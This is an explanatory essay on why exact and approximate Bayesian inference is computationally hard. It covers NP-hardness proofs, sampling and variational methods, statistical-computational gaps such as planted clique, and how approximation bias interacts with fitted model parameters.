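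The observer can't save time by considering each odour separately. Suppose one receptor responds to odours A and B, another responds to B and C, and each odour present adds 1 to the response. If both receptors read 1, either B is present alone or A and C are present together. With a 10% prior for each odour, these explanations have joint probabilities of 0.081 and 0.009, so the posterior probability of B alone is 90%. Whether A is present depends on whether B is, which depends on whether C is.

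Vision has the same difficulty. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* considers someone looking for a light switch in a dim room, who has to infer the orientation of an edge at every point in the image. With eight possible orientations at each of a hundred points, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

### What "NP-hard" means

Adding up every combination is only the most obvious method, and there might be a faster one. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

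NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of switches meets every condition on a list, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". Checking one setting is easy, but finding one that works may mean searching through a huge number. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

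NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so some large instances of an NP-hard problem may still be quick to solve. It also doesn't determine how long instances of any particular size take.

### Cooper's proof

A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a generative model drawn as a diagram. Each variable has arrows coming from its parents, the variables it directly depends on, and a table of its probabilities for every combination of their values. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. His proof relies mainly on the fact that a belief network can encode a satisfiability problem, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

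A network can represent three switches, each set by a fair coin, and three conditions: switch 1 or switch 2 is on; switch 1 is off or switch 3 is on; and switch 2 or switch 3 is off. Each condition has a variable that is true if the condition is met, and a final variable is true if all three are met. Only two of the eight settings meet all three conditions (switch 2 alone on, or only switches 1 and 3 on), so the final variable is true with probability 2/8.

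For n switches, this probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. It is above zero exactly when a solution exists, so a fast algorithm for computing it would also solve satisfiability. It would even count the solutions, which seems to be harder. In the proof, the network has to combine the conditions a few at a time, because a variable that depended directly on a thousand conditions would need a table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows.

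### A rough answer can be just as hard

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is also NP-hard to approximate a posterior probability within a fixed error, whether the error is measured as a difference or a ratio. For differences, the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* adds that the error must be below 0.5, because an answer of "50%" is never off by more than 0.5.

This may seem surprising. If only one setting of 30 switches meets the conditions, the final variable has a probability of about one in a billion, and "zero" is an excellent approximation. But conditioning on a rare event can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two boxes is in use. The first sets 30 switches at random and rings a bell if they meet all the conditions. The second ignores the switches and rings the bell with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Someone hears the bell. If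 exactly one setting meets the conditions, the probability that the first box is in use is

2⁻³⁰ / (2⁻³⁰ + 2⁻⁴⁰) = 0.999.

If no setting does, it is zero. Even an answer that may be wrong by 0.49 would show whether a solution exists.

The result also holds for randomised algorithms, unless they can solve every problem in NP quickly. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, compare ways of relaxing the problem for an algorithm that can call a solver for NP problems. They argue that only allowing both an error in the ratio and a small chance of failure provably makes inference easier.

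The bell example needs extreme probabilities, because the conditions are either met or not and the second box almost never rings. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, confirm that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain such probabilities. Huggins explains that, without them, Dagum and Luby's randomised algorithm can approximate the posterior quickly. A variable's parents must not change the probability of any of its values by too large a factor. The shiny floor network easily meets this requirement, since wetness changes the probability of shine by a factor of 2 and the probability of a matte floor by a factor of 3. A nose with very precise receptors would violate it. By this criterion, noisier receptors would make the posterior easier to approximate, though also less informative.

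### Is it easier just to choose well?

A person on a shiny floor can decide how to act by knowing only whether the probability that it is wet exceeds 0.1. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, asks whether choosing an action is easier than computing a probability. The decision maker knows exactly how the signal is generated but has no table of likelihoods, like an investor who understands a company's accounting procedures but sees only the final report. Liu proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast method always finds the best action unless one action is best in every state.

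Settling for a nearly best action doesn't help if the guarantee must hold after every possible signal. Suppose careful walking is worth 10 on any floor, while normal walking is worth 11 on a dry floor and 1 on a wet one. Someone who always walks carefully gets at least 10/11 (about 91%) of the best possible value without looking at the floor. Liu's theorem implies that no fast deterministic method can guarantee more than this for every process that might generate the signal, even when there are only two possible signals.

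The problem is easier for a decision maker who cares only about average performance. The bell rings less than once in a billion trials, so misinterpreting it barely affects the average. Liu shows that if there are few possible signals, the decision maker can simulate the process many times, count how often each state occurs with each signal, and use the counts to choose well with high probability. But if the number of possible signals is unlimited, as in smell, no fast method can guarantee doing better than ignoring them.

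### Networks that are easy

Some networks allow exact inference in very little time. Suppose 30 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. Then

p(z₂) = Σ p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₁),

where the sum runs over the two values of z₁. The same step gives p(z₃) from p(z₂), and so on. Each step takes four multiplications, so the whole chain takes 116 instead of a sum over a billion combinations. Observations along the chain add only a little work. A similar method works for tree-structured networks if each variable has only a few parents.

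For other networks, the difficulty of exact inference depends mainly on the treewidth, which roughly measures how far the network is from being a tree. With n yes-or-no variables and treewidth t, exact inference takes on the order of n × 2ᵗ steps. For 100 variables, that is 800 steps at treewidth 3 and about 10¹⁷ at treewidth 50. Two odours that stimulate the same receptor count as connected, so if every receptor responds to all 30 odours, the treewidth is 30 and the method saves no computation.

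*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proves that no algorithm can perform inference in polynomial time on all networks of large treewidth. The proof assumes that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The theorem covers algorithms that must accept any probability tables, so inference can still be easy in particular networks with a large treewidth, such as the linear model with normal distributions.

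### Does approximation solve the problem?

Psychologists who describe thinking as Bayesian inference generally accept that exact inference is intractable, and many reply that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that approximation alone doesn't make inference tractable. Their example is the most probable explanation, the most probable combination of truth values for a set of hypotheses. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination that is nearly as probable or one whose probability exceeds any fixed threshold between 0 and 1.

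They acknowledge that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well in practice. They argue that these algorithms succeed on a restricted set of problems, while the psychological theory covers all problems. They recommend restricting the theory too, for example to networks of small treewidth, where exact inference is also tractable.

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford had argued that people may use "more or less reliable heuristics which often solve the problem" and need not perform the calculations in the theory, just as a bird can fly without knowing aerodynamics. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) responds that a heuristic's output must differ from that of the intractable calculation on infinitely many inputs, so the two can't both describe what people do.

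This is a serious problem for the claim that people compute the posterior. It matters less if the posterior is only a standard for judging people's answers, because a heuristic can then be useful without matching it everywhere. Chater and Oaksford are also right that everyday problems may be much easier than the worst case. The hardness theorems don't rule this out, but it explains little until someone identifies what makes those problems easier.

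In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij ask researchers to say what they mean by approximation, name the features that make the problem easy, prove that these features make it easy, and give evidence that real problems have them. Defining approximation matters because an answer can be nearly as probable as the best one without resembling it. Suppose a receptor's response to odours A, B and C is 50, 31 and 20, with noise that has a standard deviation of 2, and each odour has a 50% prior probability of being present. If the receptor reads 50, the best explanation is A alone. B and C together predict 51 and are 88% as probable, but this explanation disagrees with the best one about whether each of the three odours is present.

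Kwisthout and van Rooij also consider an observer who wants the explanation that is best in most possible worlds, where each world is one setting of the variables that are neither observed nor of interest. The observer samples a few worlds at random and takes a majority vote. If one explanation is best in 90% of worlds, the observer picks it 97% of the time with three samples. If it is best in only 50.1%, the observer needs about 680,000 samples to be right 95% of the time. They prove that a few samples are enough if treewidth is small, each variable has few values, and most worlds agree on the best explanation. They cite some theoretical support for the idea that human beliefs meet the last condition but know of no direct test.

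### Sampling

Sampling methods replace the posterior with a collection of possible states drawn from it. The share of samples in which a floor is wet estimates the probability that it is wet. For a probability of 0.182, a hundred independent samples give a typical error of 0.039, and ten thousand give 0.0039. This error doesn't depend on how many other variables the model has, but the samples are difficult to obtain.

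One way to approximate the posterior is to draw states from the prior and weight each by its likelihood. Of a thousand simulated floors, about 100 are wet and get a weight of 0.8, and 900 are dry and get a weight of 0.4. The weighted share of wet floors is 80/(80 + 360), which is the correct 0.182. But if the data strongly favour one combination of 30 odours and each odour has a 50% prior, about one draw in a billion will match it, and nearly all the others will get negligible weight.

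Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from some state and repeatedly proposes a small change. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change to a more probable state, and otherwise accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new state's posterior probability to the old one's. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels from this ratio, so the method doesn't need to calculate it. On the shiny floor, the chain always accepts a move from wet to dry, and accepts a move from dry to wet with probability 0.08/0.36 = 0.222. In the long run it spends 0.222/1.222 of its time on "wet", which is again 0.182.

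Gershman and Beck note that the error of sampling methods eventually vanishes, though this may take a great deal of computation. In the example with three odours, suppose the receptors' noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the chain changes one odour at a time. To get from "B alone" to "A and C", the chain has to pass through combinations that fit the readings badly, so it leaves "B alone" only about once in 3.6 million steps. Until then, every sample contains B, and the observer has no sign that another explanation has a 10% probability.

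A short chain also stays close to where it started. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* suggests that this may explain anchoring, in which people's estimates of, for example, the year of Beethoven's birth stay too close to an irrelevant number they have just seen. Methods that follow several hypotheses at once can lose the right one early. Gershman and Beck give the example of "the horse raced past the barn fell", a sentence that is hard to understand because its first words favour the wrong grammatical reading.

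Posterior sampling can be intractable even when the scene's prior is easy to sample and the measurement is linear. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) cites a 2024 proof by Gupta and colleagues, which assumes the existence of one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, a scene might contain a password and a scrambled copy of it. Anyone can generate such scenes by choosing a password and scrambling it. But if an observer sees only the scrambled copy, a posterior sample would reveal the password.

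*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) points out that such a problem becomes easy once the observer has a rough estimate of the answer. If each digit of the password is 0 or 1, an estimate within a third of each digit's true value identifies the whole password, and the observer then only has to sample from a bell curve. The whole difficulty may therefore be finding the right region.

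### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the calculation into a search for the best member of a simpler family of distributions. Write r(z) for a member of that family. The usual method chooses r to minimise KL(r‖p), where p is the exact posterior. This may look circular, since p is unknown, but

KL(r‖p) = log p(x) − Σ r(z) log [ p(x, z) / r(z) ],

where the sum runs over z. The first term doesn't depend on r, so it's enough to maximise the sum, which contains only the joint probability. A common choice is a factorised family, which treats the latent variables as independent.

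Suppose that the exact posterior for the temperatures of two neighbouring rooms is normal, with a variance of 1 for each (in convenient units) and a correlation of 0.9. For a factorised normal distribution with the correct means and variances v₁ and v₂, the divergence is, apart from a constant,

½ [ (v₁ + v₂)/(1 − 0.9²) − log v₁ − log v₂ ].

Setting the derivatives to zero gives v₁ = v₂ = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This is the variance one temperature would have if the observer knew the other exactly, but the observer knows neither. Minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖r), gives the correct variances but requires averages under the posterior that the observer can't compute.

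| | Variance of each temperature | Variance of their sum | Variance of their difference | 95% intervals that contain a room's temperature | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 95% | 0 |
| Factorised, minimising KL(r‖p) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 61% | 3.43 |
| Factorised, minimising KL(p‖r) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 95% | 0.83 |

Both approximations have the correct means, so neither adds any squared error, but they misstate the uncertainty in different ways. The usual method greatly understates the uncertainty about the average temperature of the two rooms and overstates the uncertainty about which is warmer.

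The supplement to *Beyond prediction* (2015) shows that, for normal distributions, the usual method never overestimates a variable's variance and gets it exactly right only if the variable is uncorrelated with the others. Changing the divergence can't remove every error. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that if the variables are correlated in the exact distribution, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three things: each variable's variance, each variable's precision (for normal distributions, one divided by its variance once all the others are known), or a measure of the distribution's overall spread.

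Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink with more computing time, because the exact posterior isn't in the family. When there are several separate explanations, the method may also settle on just one. For the three odours, the best factorised approximation makes it almost certain that B alone is present. A search that starts near "A and C" can get stuck there instead, and assign a probability near 1 to an explanation that has a probability of 10% under the exact posterior.

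A richer family of distributions reduces these errors, but a fast algorithm may still fail to find a close approximation. *On the Approximation Complexity of Matrix Product Operator (MPO) Born Machines* (2026) considers distributions that let us quickly calculate the probability of any range of values. It proves that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can always find such a distribution within a small KL divergence of the target.

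### Amortised inference

Sampling and variational methods normally start over with each observation. Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance by training a direct mapping, like the network that learned to estimate reflectance from luminance, on examples that the generative model produces. The trained mapping can process a new observation almost immediately. With enough training examples and a flexible enough mapping, the results come close to the model's exact posterior.

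In practice, the mapping adds its own error to that of the approximating family. Margossian and colleagues note that amortisation restricts the family further, because one mapping must serve all observations. Suppose half of all images are clear, with a posterior variance of 0.1, and half are blurred, with a variance of 0.9. A mapping that gets every mean right but can output only one variance minimises its average log loss by outputting 0.5. Its 95% intervals almost always contain the true value for clear images, but do so only 86% of the time for blurred ones. A separate variational calculation for each image would avoid this error.

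The mapping also depends on the training examples. If a network learned from a million simulated trials of the two boxes, the bell would almost certainly not have rung in any of them. Van Rooij and colleagues make a related point about the suggestion that evolution or childhood learning has already done the hard calculations. People can understand an unlimited number of new sentences and scenes, so nobody could have stored all the answers beforehand. The mapping has to generalise, and its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is not guaranteed.

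An observer can reduce these errors by using the quick answer only as a starting point. The mapping proposes a likely region and a sampler then explores it, much as the fast detectors in Yuille and Kersten's account of vision propose a face for a generative model to check. This should help most when the main difficulty is finding the right region. But if the mapping proposes "B alone" for the three odours, a sampler that changes one odour at a time will still take millions of steps to reach "A and C".

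## How much accuracy must be given up for speed?

The hardness results in the previous section concern the worst case, and a method that fails on a contrived network may still work on nearly all data found in practice. To measure how much accuracy is lost for speed, researchers study problems in which the data are random, the observer knows exactly how they were generated, and only computing time is limited. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys problems with a statistical-computational gap, a range of signal strengths at which the data suffice for an answer but no known efficient algorithm finds it.

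### A hidden group among a million people

In the planted clique problem, each pair among a million people is acquainted with probability one half. Someone then picks k of the people at random and introduces them all to one another, forming a clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone else. The task is to find the clique, or at least detect it, from the list of who knows whom.

Cliques also arise by chance. In a random graph with n vertices, the largest has about 2 log₂ n members. For a million people this formula gives 40, and a more exact calculation gives 33. The expected number of chance cliques with 40 members is about 10⁻⁴³, so a clique of that size is almost certainly planted. But finding it by exhaustive search would mean checking about 10¹⁹² sets of 40 people.

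One fast way to find a planted group is to count each person's acquaintances. People have about 500,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 500. Members of a planted group of 10,000 have about 5,000 extra, so they are easy to identify. If the group has only 1,000 members, they have about 500 extra, and more than 150,000 outsiders have at least that many extra by chance.

Spectral methods use all the connections at once. They fill a table with 1 for each acquainted pair and −1 for each unacquainted pair, then compute its leading eigenvector to find a set of people who are unusually well connected to one another. A group becomes detectable from the largest eigenvalue once it has about √n members, or 1,000 here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) lists several other methods that work at sizes of this order. The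 best of the nearly linear-time ones (Deshpande and Montanari, 2015) recovers groups as small as about 0.61√n.

Guessing can extend these methods to smaller groups. Suppose the group has 450 members, too few for Deshpande and Montanari's algorithm. Pick one person at random and keep only that person's acquaintances, about 500,000 people. If the person is a member, the other 449 members all remain, which is 0.63 times the square root of 500,000 and enough for the algorithm to work. Picking a member takes about 2,200 guesses on average. For a group of 40, the same method requires guessing nine members at once, which takes about 10⁴⁰ guesses.

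Kunisky and Mao improve on this by counting small patterns of connections with fast matrix multiplication. The table applies their results to a million people. The times are rough estimates based on a billion steps per second, with constant factors ignored.

| Smallest group found | Running time grows as | Time for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | n^2.00 | 17 minutes |
| 332 | n^2.37 | 2 days |
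| 215 | n^2.79 | 2 years |
| 107 | n^3.72 | 670,000 years |
| 76 | n^4.20 | 500 million years |

These are the best known times, but nobody has proved they are the lowest possible. All the algorithms in the table need groups that grow in proportion to √n. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for groups that grow more slowly.

### Sparse principal component analysis

Planted clique has little practical use, but it is closely related to useful problems such as sparse principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse version, that direction involves only a few of the measured variables. Suppose a biologist measures 10,000 genes in each of 10,000 patients, and some hidden process makes 25 of the genes vary together. Every gene has a variance of 1 apart from this process, which adds variance β along one direction involving those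 25.

*Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012) analyses an exhaustive test, which finds the largest variance within every possible set of k variables. The paper shows that, with N patients, this test detects a β of order √(k/N), up to constant and logarithmic factors, and that no test can do much better. For the biologist, that β is about 0.05, but the test would have to search 6 × 10⁷⁴ sets of 25 genes.

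The quick alternative is to look at each gene's variance separately. The hidden process adds only about β/k to each variance, and an estimate of a variance from N patients has a typical error of √(2/N), so β must be of order k/√N, or about 0.25, for this method to detect the process. According to Wein, no known efficient method does essentially better when k is below about √n and there are about as many patients as genes. To use a fast method, the biologist therefore needs a signal that is stronger by a factor of √k, or 5.

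*Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) gives evidence that fast methods cannot avoid this loss of accuracy. It uses a reduction, which converts one problem into another so that a fast solution to the second would also solve the first. In a simplified version, two million people are split in half, with one half as the rows of a table and the other half as the columns. Each entry is 1 if the two people are acquainted and −1 if they are not. Each row then has all its signs flipped with probability one half. The rows are then treated as patients and the columns as genes.

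Without a planted group, this table is just noise. If there is a group with k members in each half, then k of the m rows have matching entries in the same k columns, which adds a variance of about k²/m in a direction involving only those columns. This exceeds the quick method's limit of k/√m when k is above √m, the usual barrier for planted clique. A fast detector that worked at the statistical limit of √(k/m) would find groups larger than about the cube root of m, which for a million rows is about 100 instead of 1,000. If planted clique is as hard as it seems, no such detector exists.

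The reduction produces data made up of 1s and −1s, and a detector built for normally distributed data might fail on them. Berthet and Rigollet therefore required detectors to work on a wider class of distributions. *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (2013) notes this change to the original problem, and adds that Berthet and Rigollet's bound applies only when the number of relevant variables grows more slowly than the square root of the total.

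### What low-degree polynomials can tell us

Reductions show only that problems are about equally hard, so the evidence that any of them is hard must come from elsewhere. For planted clique, much of it comes from studying polynomials in the entries of the table. The number of acquainted pairs is a polynomial of degree 1. Multiplying the three entries of 1 or −1 for each trio of people and adding up the results gives a polynomial of degree 3.

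In a random graph of a million people, this sum averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 4 × 10⁸. A planted group adds 1 for each trio inside it, so a group of 40 adds about 10,000, which is far too little to notice, while a group of 3,000 adds about 4.5 × 10⁹, which is unmistakable. For a pattern of v people, a group of k in a graph of n produces a signal of about kᵛ against noise of about n^(v/2), a ratio of roughly (k/√n)ᵛ. Larger patterns therefore make the group easier to detect when k is above √n and harder to detect when it is below.

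Wein reports a theorem that rules out detection by combining many patterns, up to a certain polynomial degree. If k grows more slowly than n^c for some c below 1/2, no polynomial of degree much below (log n / log log n)² separates graphs with a planted group from graphs without one. A polynomial "separates" them if the difference between its averages on the two kinds of graph is at least comparable to its standard deviations. If k grows faster than n^c for some c above 1/2, counting acquainted pairs is enough to detect the group.

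The theorem matters because polynomials of degree about log n can approximate many of the best known algorithms, including many spectral methods. But it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of another kind. It doesn't even rule out every test that compares a low-degree polynomial with a cutoff, because it is only about the polynomials' averages and variances. A proof that no efficient algorithm exists would imply P ≠ NP, and nobody knows how to prove this even by assuming P ≠ NP.

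In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if low-degree polynomials fail on a problem, all efficient algorithms fail too, provided that the problem is symmetric and contains enough noise. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) disproved a version about longer running times in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. In July 2026, Mao disproved the polynomial-time version in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. With help from ChatGPT models, Mao constructed random graphs in which every small enough set of edges looks exactly like coin flips. A test based on Gaussian elimination still recognises these graphs in time proportional to their size, even after a small fixed share of the edges has changed at random.

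Mao's graphs have a special algebraic structure, but Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) found a failure in a more natural problem in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*. In this problem, a small share of the data points lie at zero and the rest are spread out. Checking whether several points are close to zero is enough to detect this, yet even polynomials of very high degree cannot detect it.

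The method can also overestimate how hard it is to find the cliques that arise by chance. A greedy algorithm goes through the people in order and adds each one who knows everybody chosen so far. It finds a clique of about log₂ n people, or 20 in a million, which approaches half the size of the largest clique as n grows. In 1976 Richard Karp asked whether any efficient algorithm does better, and the question is still open. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Warnke, 2026) proves that an algorithm that must decide on each person in turn, with only a little look-ahead, cannot beat the greedy one by a fixed percentage, however long it computes. (The paper studies groups of mutual strangers, which is the same problem with edges and non-edges swapped.) It also cites a conjecture that low-degree polynomials cannot find cliques of even 0.9 log₂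 n people, which is fewer than the greedy algorithm finds.

Lower bounds for other classes of algorithms can mislead as well. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe a problem with p dimensions in which algorithms limited to noisy averages of the data need at least about p³ samples, while an efficient spectral method needs only about p². For planted clique, however, several different classes of algorithms fail when the group is smaller than √n, and none of the counterexamples finds the group faster. The case for a real barrier there is still strong, but a low-degree bound for a new problem deserves less trust on its own than it did in 2024.

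### Has anyone proved or closed a gap?

The hardness of planted clique was still an open question in November 2026, when *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) stated it as a conjecture and built an encryption scheme on it. Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, in October. The refutation removes the support for the treewidth theorem in the previous section, but the hypothesis was about worst cases.

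One gap did close in 2026, in a problem much like the one with thirty smells. A radio receiver has to recover N signs, each +1 or −1, from N noisy measurements, each of which mixes all the signs with random weights. An exhaustive search recovers every sign once the signal-to-noise ratio reaches about 2 log N, but until then the best guarantee for an efficient method had required 4 log N. For a thousand signs, these ratios are about 14 and 28.

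*Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood Threshold* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents a proof by GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 that a simple method works at 2 log N, in about N³ operations. The method computes a linear estimate, rounds each number to +1 or −1, and then repeatedly flips whichever sign most improves the fit. The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so the method's success depends on the weights being random. Methods from statistical physics had already predicted that 2 log N was the right threshold, so only a proof was missing. The result is therefore little evidence about planted clique, where fast methods are predicted to fall short of the statistical limit.

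### Buying speed with data

The biologist can instead recruit more patients. For a given β, the exhaustive test needs about k/β² patients and the quick one about k²/β². So with 25 times as many patients, the biologist can compute 10,000 separate variances rather than search through 6 × 10⁷⁴ sets of genes.

In 2013, Venkat Chandrasekaran and Michael Jordan described a general way to trade accuracy for speed. In their problem, each sample is the same unknown object plus noise, and the object belongs to a known set. The natural method is to average the samples and then find the nearest point in the set (or in its convex hull), but finding that point may be very hard. Using a larger, simpler set makes this step faster but removes less of the noise, so the statistician needs more samples to reach the same accuracy.

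Suppose 100 people are split into two camps, and a 100 × 100 table records which pairs are in the same camp. The plain average of the samples leaves noise in all 10,000 entries. Moving to the nearest table in which each entry is a row score times a column score leaves only 199 free numbers, so skipping this step requires about fifty times as many samples for the same accuracy. Reading the extra samples also takes time, so skipping the step is faster only if the step would have taken longer than reading them. Berthet and Rigollet point out that Chandrasekaran and Jordan compare upper bounds, which describe what particular methods achieve. Chandrasekaran and Jordan's results therefore only suggest that every fast method needs more samples.

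### Three sources of error

If data are plentiful, computing time may be the real limit on what a learner can achieve. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, from 2007, Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet split a learner's excess loss into three parts:

excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

The approximation error is the excess loss of the best model in the learner's family, so it is the error due to misspecification, which more data cannot remove. The estimation error comes from choosing a model using a finite sample. The optimisation error comes from stopping the calculation before it has found the model that fits the sample best. A larger family usually reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error and slows the calculation.

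This is why a crude algorithm can be the better choice. Gradient descent looks at every example before each small improvement, while stochastic gradient descent looks at one example at a time. Ignoring constants, gradient descent needs about log(1/ρ) passes through the data to bring the optimisation error down to ρ, and the stochastic version needs about 1/ρ single examples. With a million examples and ρ = 10⁻⁹, gradient descent needs about 21 million evaluations and the stochastic version needs about a billion. With ρ = 0.001, gradient descent needs about 7 million and the stochastic version needs about a thousand. If the estimation error is about 0.001 anyway, further optimisation would mostly fit chance features of the sample, and the time would be better used to process more examples.

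### How many samples is one decision worth?

The same question arises when an agent has a posterior and must act. Suppose the posterior gives one option a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. An agent that computes the posterior exactly always picks the first option and is right 70% of the time. An agent that draws one sample from the posterior and acts on it is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With three samples, the majority favours the first option 78.4% of the time, so the agent is right with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.61, only about three percentage points more than with one sample.

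In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked how many samples an agent should draw for each decision when it has many decisions to make in a row. They concluded that under reasonable assumptions about how long sampling takes, drawing very few samples, and often just one, earns the most reward over a long period. The table shows why for the 70% example. It measures time in samples and assumes that an agent that draws no samples guesses at random.

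| Samples | Right | Right decisions per 1,000 units, if acting takes 10 | Right decisions per 1,000 units, if acting takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 58% | 52.7 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 61% | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 7 | 65% | 38.2 | 6.07 |
| 11 | 67% | 31.8 | 6.02 |

If acting takes less than about six times as long as drawing a sample, the agent does best to guess. One sample is best when acting takes 10 times as long, and it beats three samples until acting takes about 34 times as long. When acting takes 100 times as long, seven samples are best.

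This could explain why people often choose each option roughly in proportion to its probability of being right, instead of always choosing the likelier one. It would also fit Drugowitsch and colleagues' suggestion that inference is imprecise because it relies on a small number of random samples.

The conclusion depends heavily on the penalty for mistakes. The table counts only right decisions. If a wrong decision loses as much as a right one gains, the average gain per decision is 0.16 with one sample and 0.23 with three, and one sample yields more per unit time than three only if acting takes less than about four times as long as drawing a sample. If an estimate is judged by squared error, the average of k samples has an expected error (1 + 1/k) times the minimum, so a single sample doubles the expected error. An agent with only one decision to make and no other use for its time gains nothing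 by hurrying.

Acting on only a few samples is especially risky when an unlikely outcome is very bad. On the shiny floor, the probability of wet is 0.182 and a fall has a loss of 10. An agent that acts on one sample usually walks normally, and its expected loss is 1.67. If it draws five samples and slows down when any of them is "wet", its expected loss is still 1.30. Slowing down on every shiny floor, without sampling, has a loss of only 1.

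Vul and colleagues also assume that samples are independent and that each takes the same time. A Markov chain may need a long run before its first useful sample, but further samples then take little time, so it makes sense to take more of them. If the chain is stuck, however, as it was at "B alone" in the example with three odours, the agent may learn no more from a thousand further samples than from the first.

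## Is the true model still the best one when computation is limited?

An observer who has the true model and can compute its posterior exactly reaches the Bayes risk, so no other model can do better on average. This guarantee doesn't cover an observer who has to approximate the posterior. If the approximation has a predictable bias, a model with the opposite bias may give better answers than the true one.

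Similarly, if a cook develops a recipe on a kitchen scale that reads 20% too high, the written quantities will be wrong, but anyone who follows them on the same scale will use the right amount of flour. If they measured the correct quantities on that scale, they would use too little.

### Two wet tiles

Suppose two neighbouring floor tiles are both wet 20% of the time and both dry 60% of the time, and each is the only wet one 10% of the time. Each tile is then wet 30% of the time. When its neighbour is dry, the odds that a tile is wet are 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. When its neighbour is wet, the odds are 0.2/0.1, which is 12 times as high. The factorised approximation, which treats the tiles as independent, gives each tile a probability r of being wet that solves

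r/(1 − r) = (1/6) × 12ʳ.

The solution is 0.226, so the approximation gives 22.6% instead of 30% with the true parameters. A learner can correct this by replacing 1/6 with 0.203, which makes the approximation give 30%. More data would not move this incorrect value towards 1/6, because the learner chose it to make the approximation's output match the real frequency.

Each tile now has a sensor that reports "wet" or "dry" and is right with a known probability. The table shows how much the approximation's squared error exceeds the minimum for each set of parameters.

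| Accuracy of each sensor | Extra error with true parameters | Extra error with fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure noise) | 2.6% | 0 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The fitted parameters do better when the sensors are poor, because the approximation then makes nearly the same error that the fitting corrected. With better sensors, the approximation can make a different error, which the fitted parameters can make worse. For example, if both sensors are 70% accurate and report "wet", the exact probability that each tile is wet is 61%. The approximation gives 68% with the true parameters and 76% with the fitted ones.

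The fitted value is also no use for other purposes. An exact calculation with 0.203 in place of 1/6 would give each tile a 37% probability of being wet, so anyone who switched to a faster computer would have to refit the parameters.

### Wainwright's result

Wainwright (2006) proved in *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields* that this kind of cancellation occurs in much larger problems. A Markov random field is a network of variables in which linked neighbours influence each other, like a whole floor of tiles. A learner first estimates the parameters from clean samples, then tries to restore a new sample from a noisy version of it. Both steps are generally infeasible to compute exactly.

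Wainwright studied a family of variational methods that always have a single best solution. His main example, tree-reweighted sum-product, builds its approximation from tree-structured parts of the network, for which exact inference is quick. The learner uses the same approximation for both steps. In the first, the learner picks the parameters at which the algorithm's output matches the frequencies in the data. With unlimited data, this gives

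algorithm's output at fitted parameters = true frequencies = exact output at true parameters.

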